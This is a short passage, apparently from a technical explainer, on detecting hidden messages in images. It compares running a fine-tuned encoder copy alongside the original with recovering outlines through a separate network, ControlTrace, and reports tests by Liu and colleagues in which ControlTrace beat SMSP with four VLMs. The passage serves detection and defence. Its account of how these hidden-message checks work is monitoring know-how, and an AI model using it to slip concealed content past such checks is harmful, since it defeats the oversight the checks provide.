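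An operator can avoid most of the disruption by keeping the old encoder and running a fine-tuned copy beside it, used only to look for hidden messages. Existing thresholds and archives then remain valid, but every picture must be encoded twice. Recovering the outline with a separate network takes less compute than this if the system already uses a VLM and the outline can replace the picture in that check. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the same trained ControlTrace network worked with four different VLMs, and it beat SMSP by 15 to 39 points on the faintest outlines with each.
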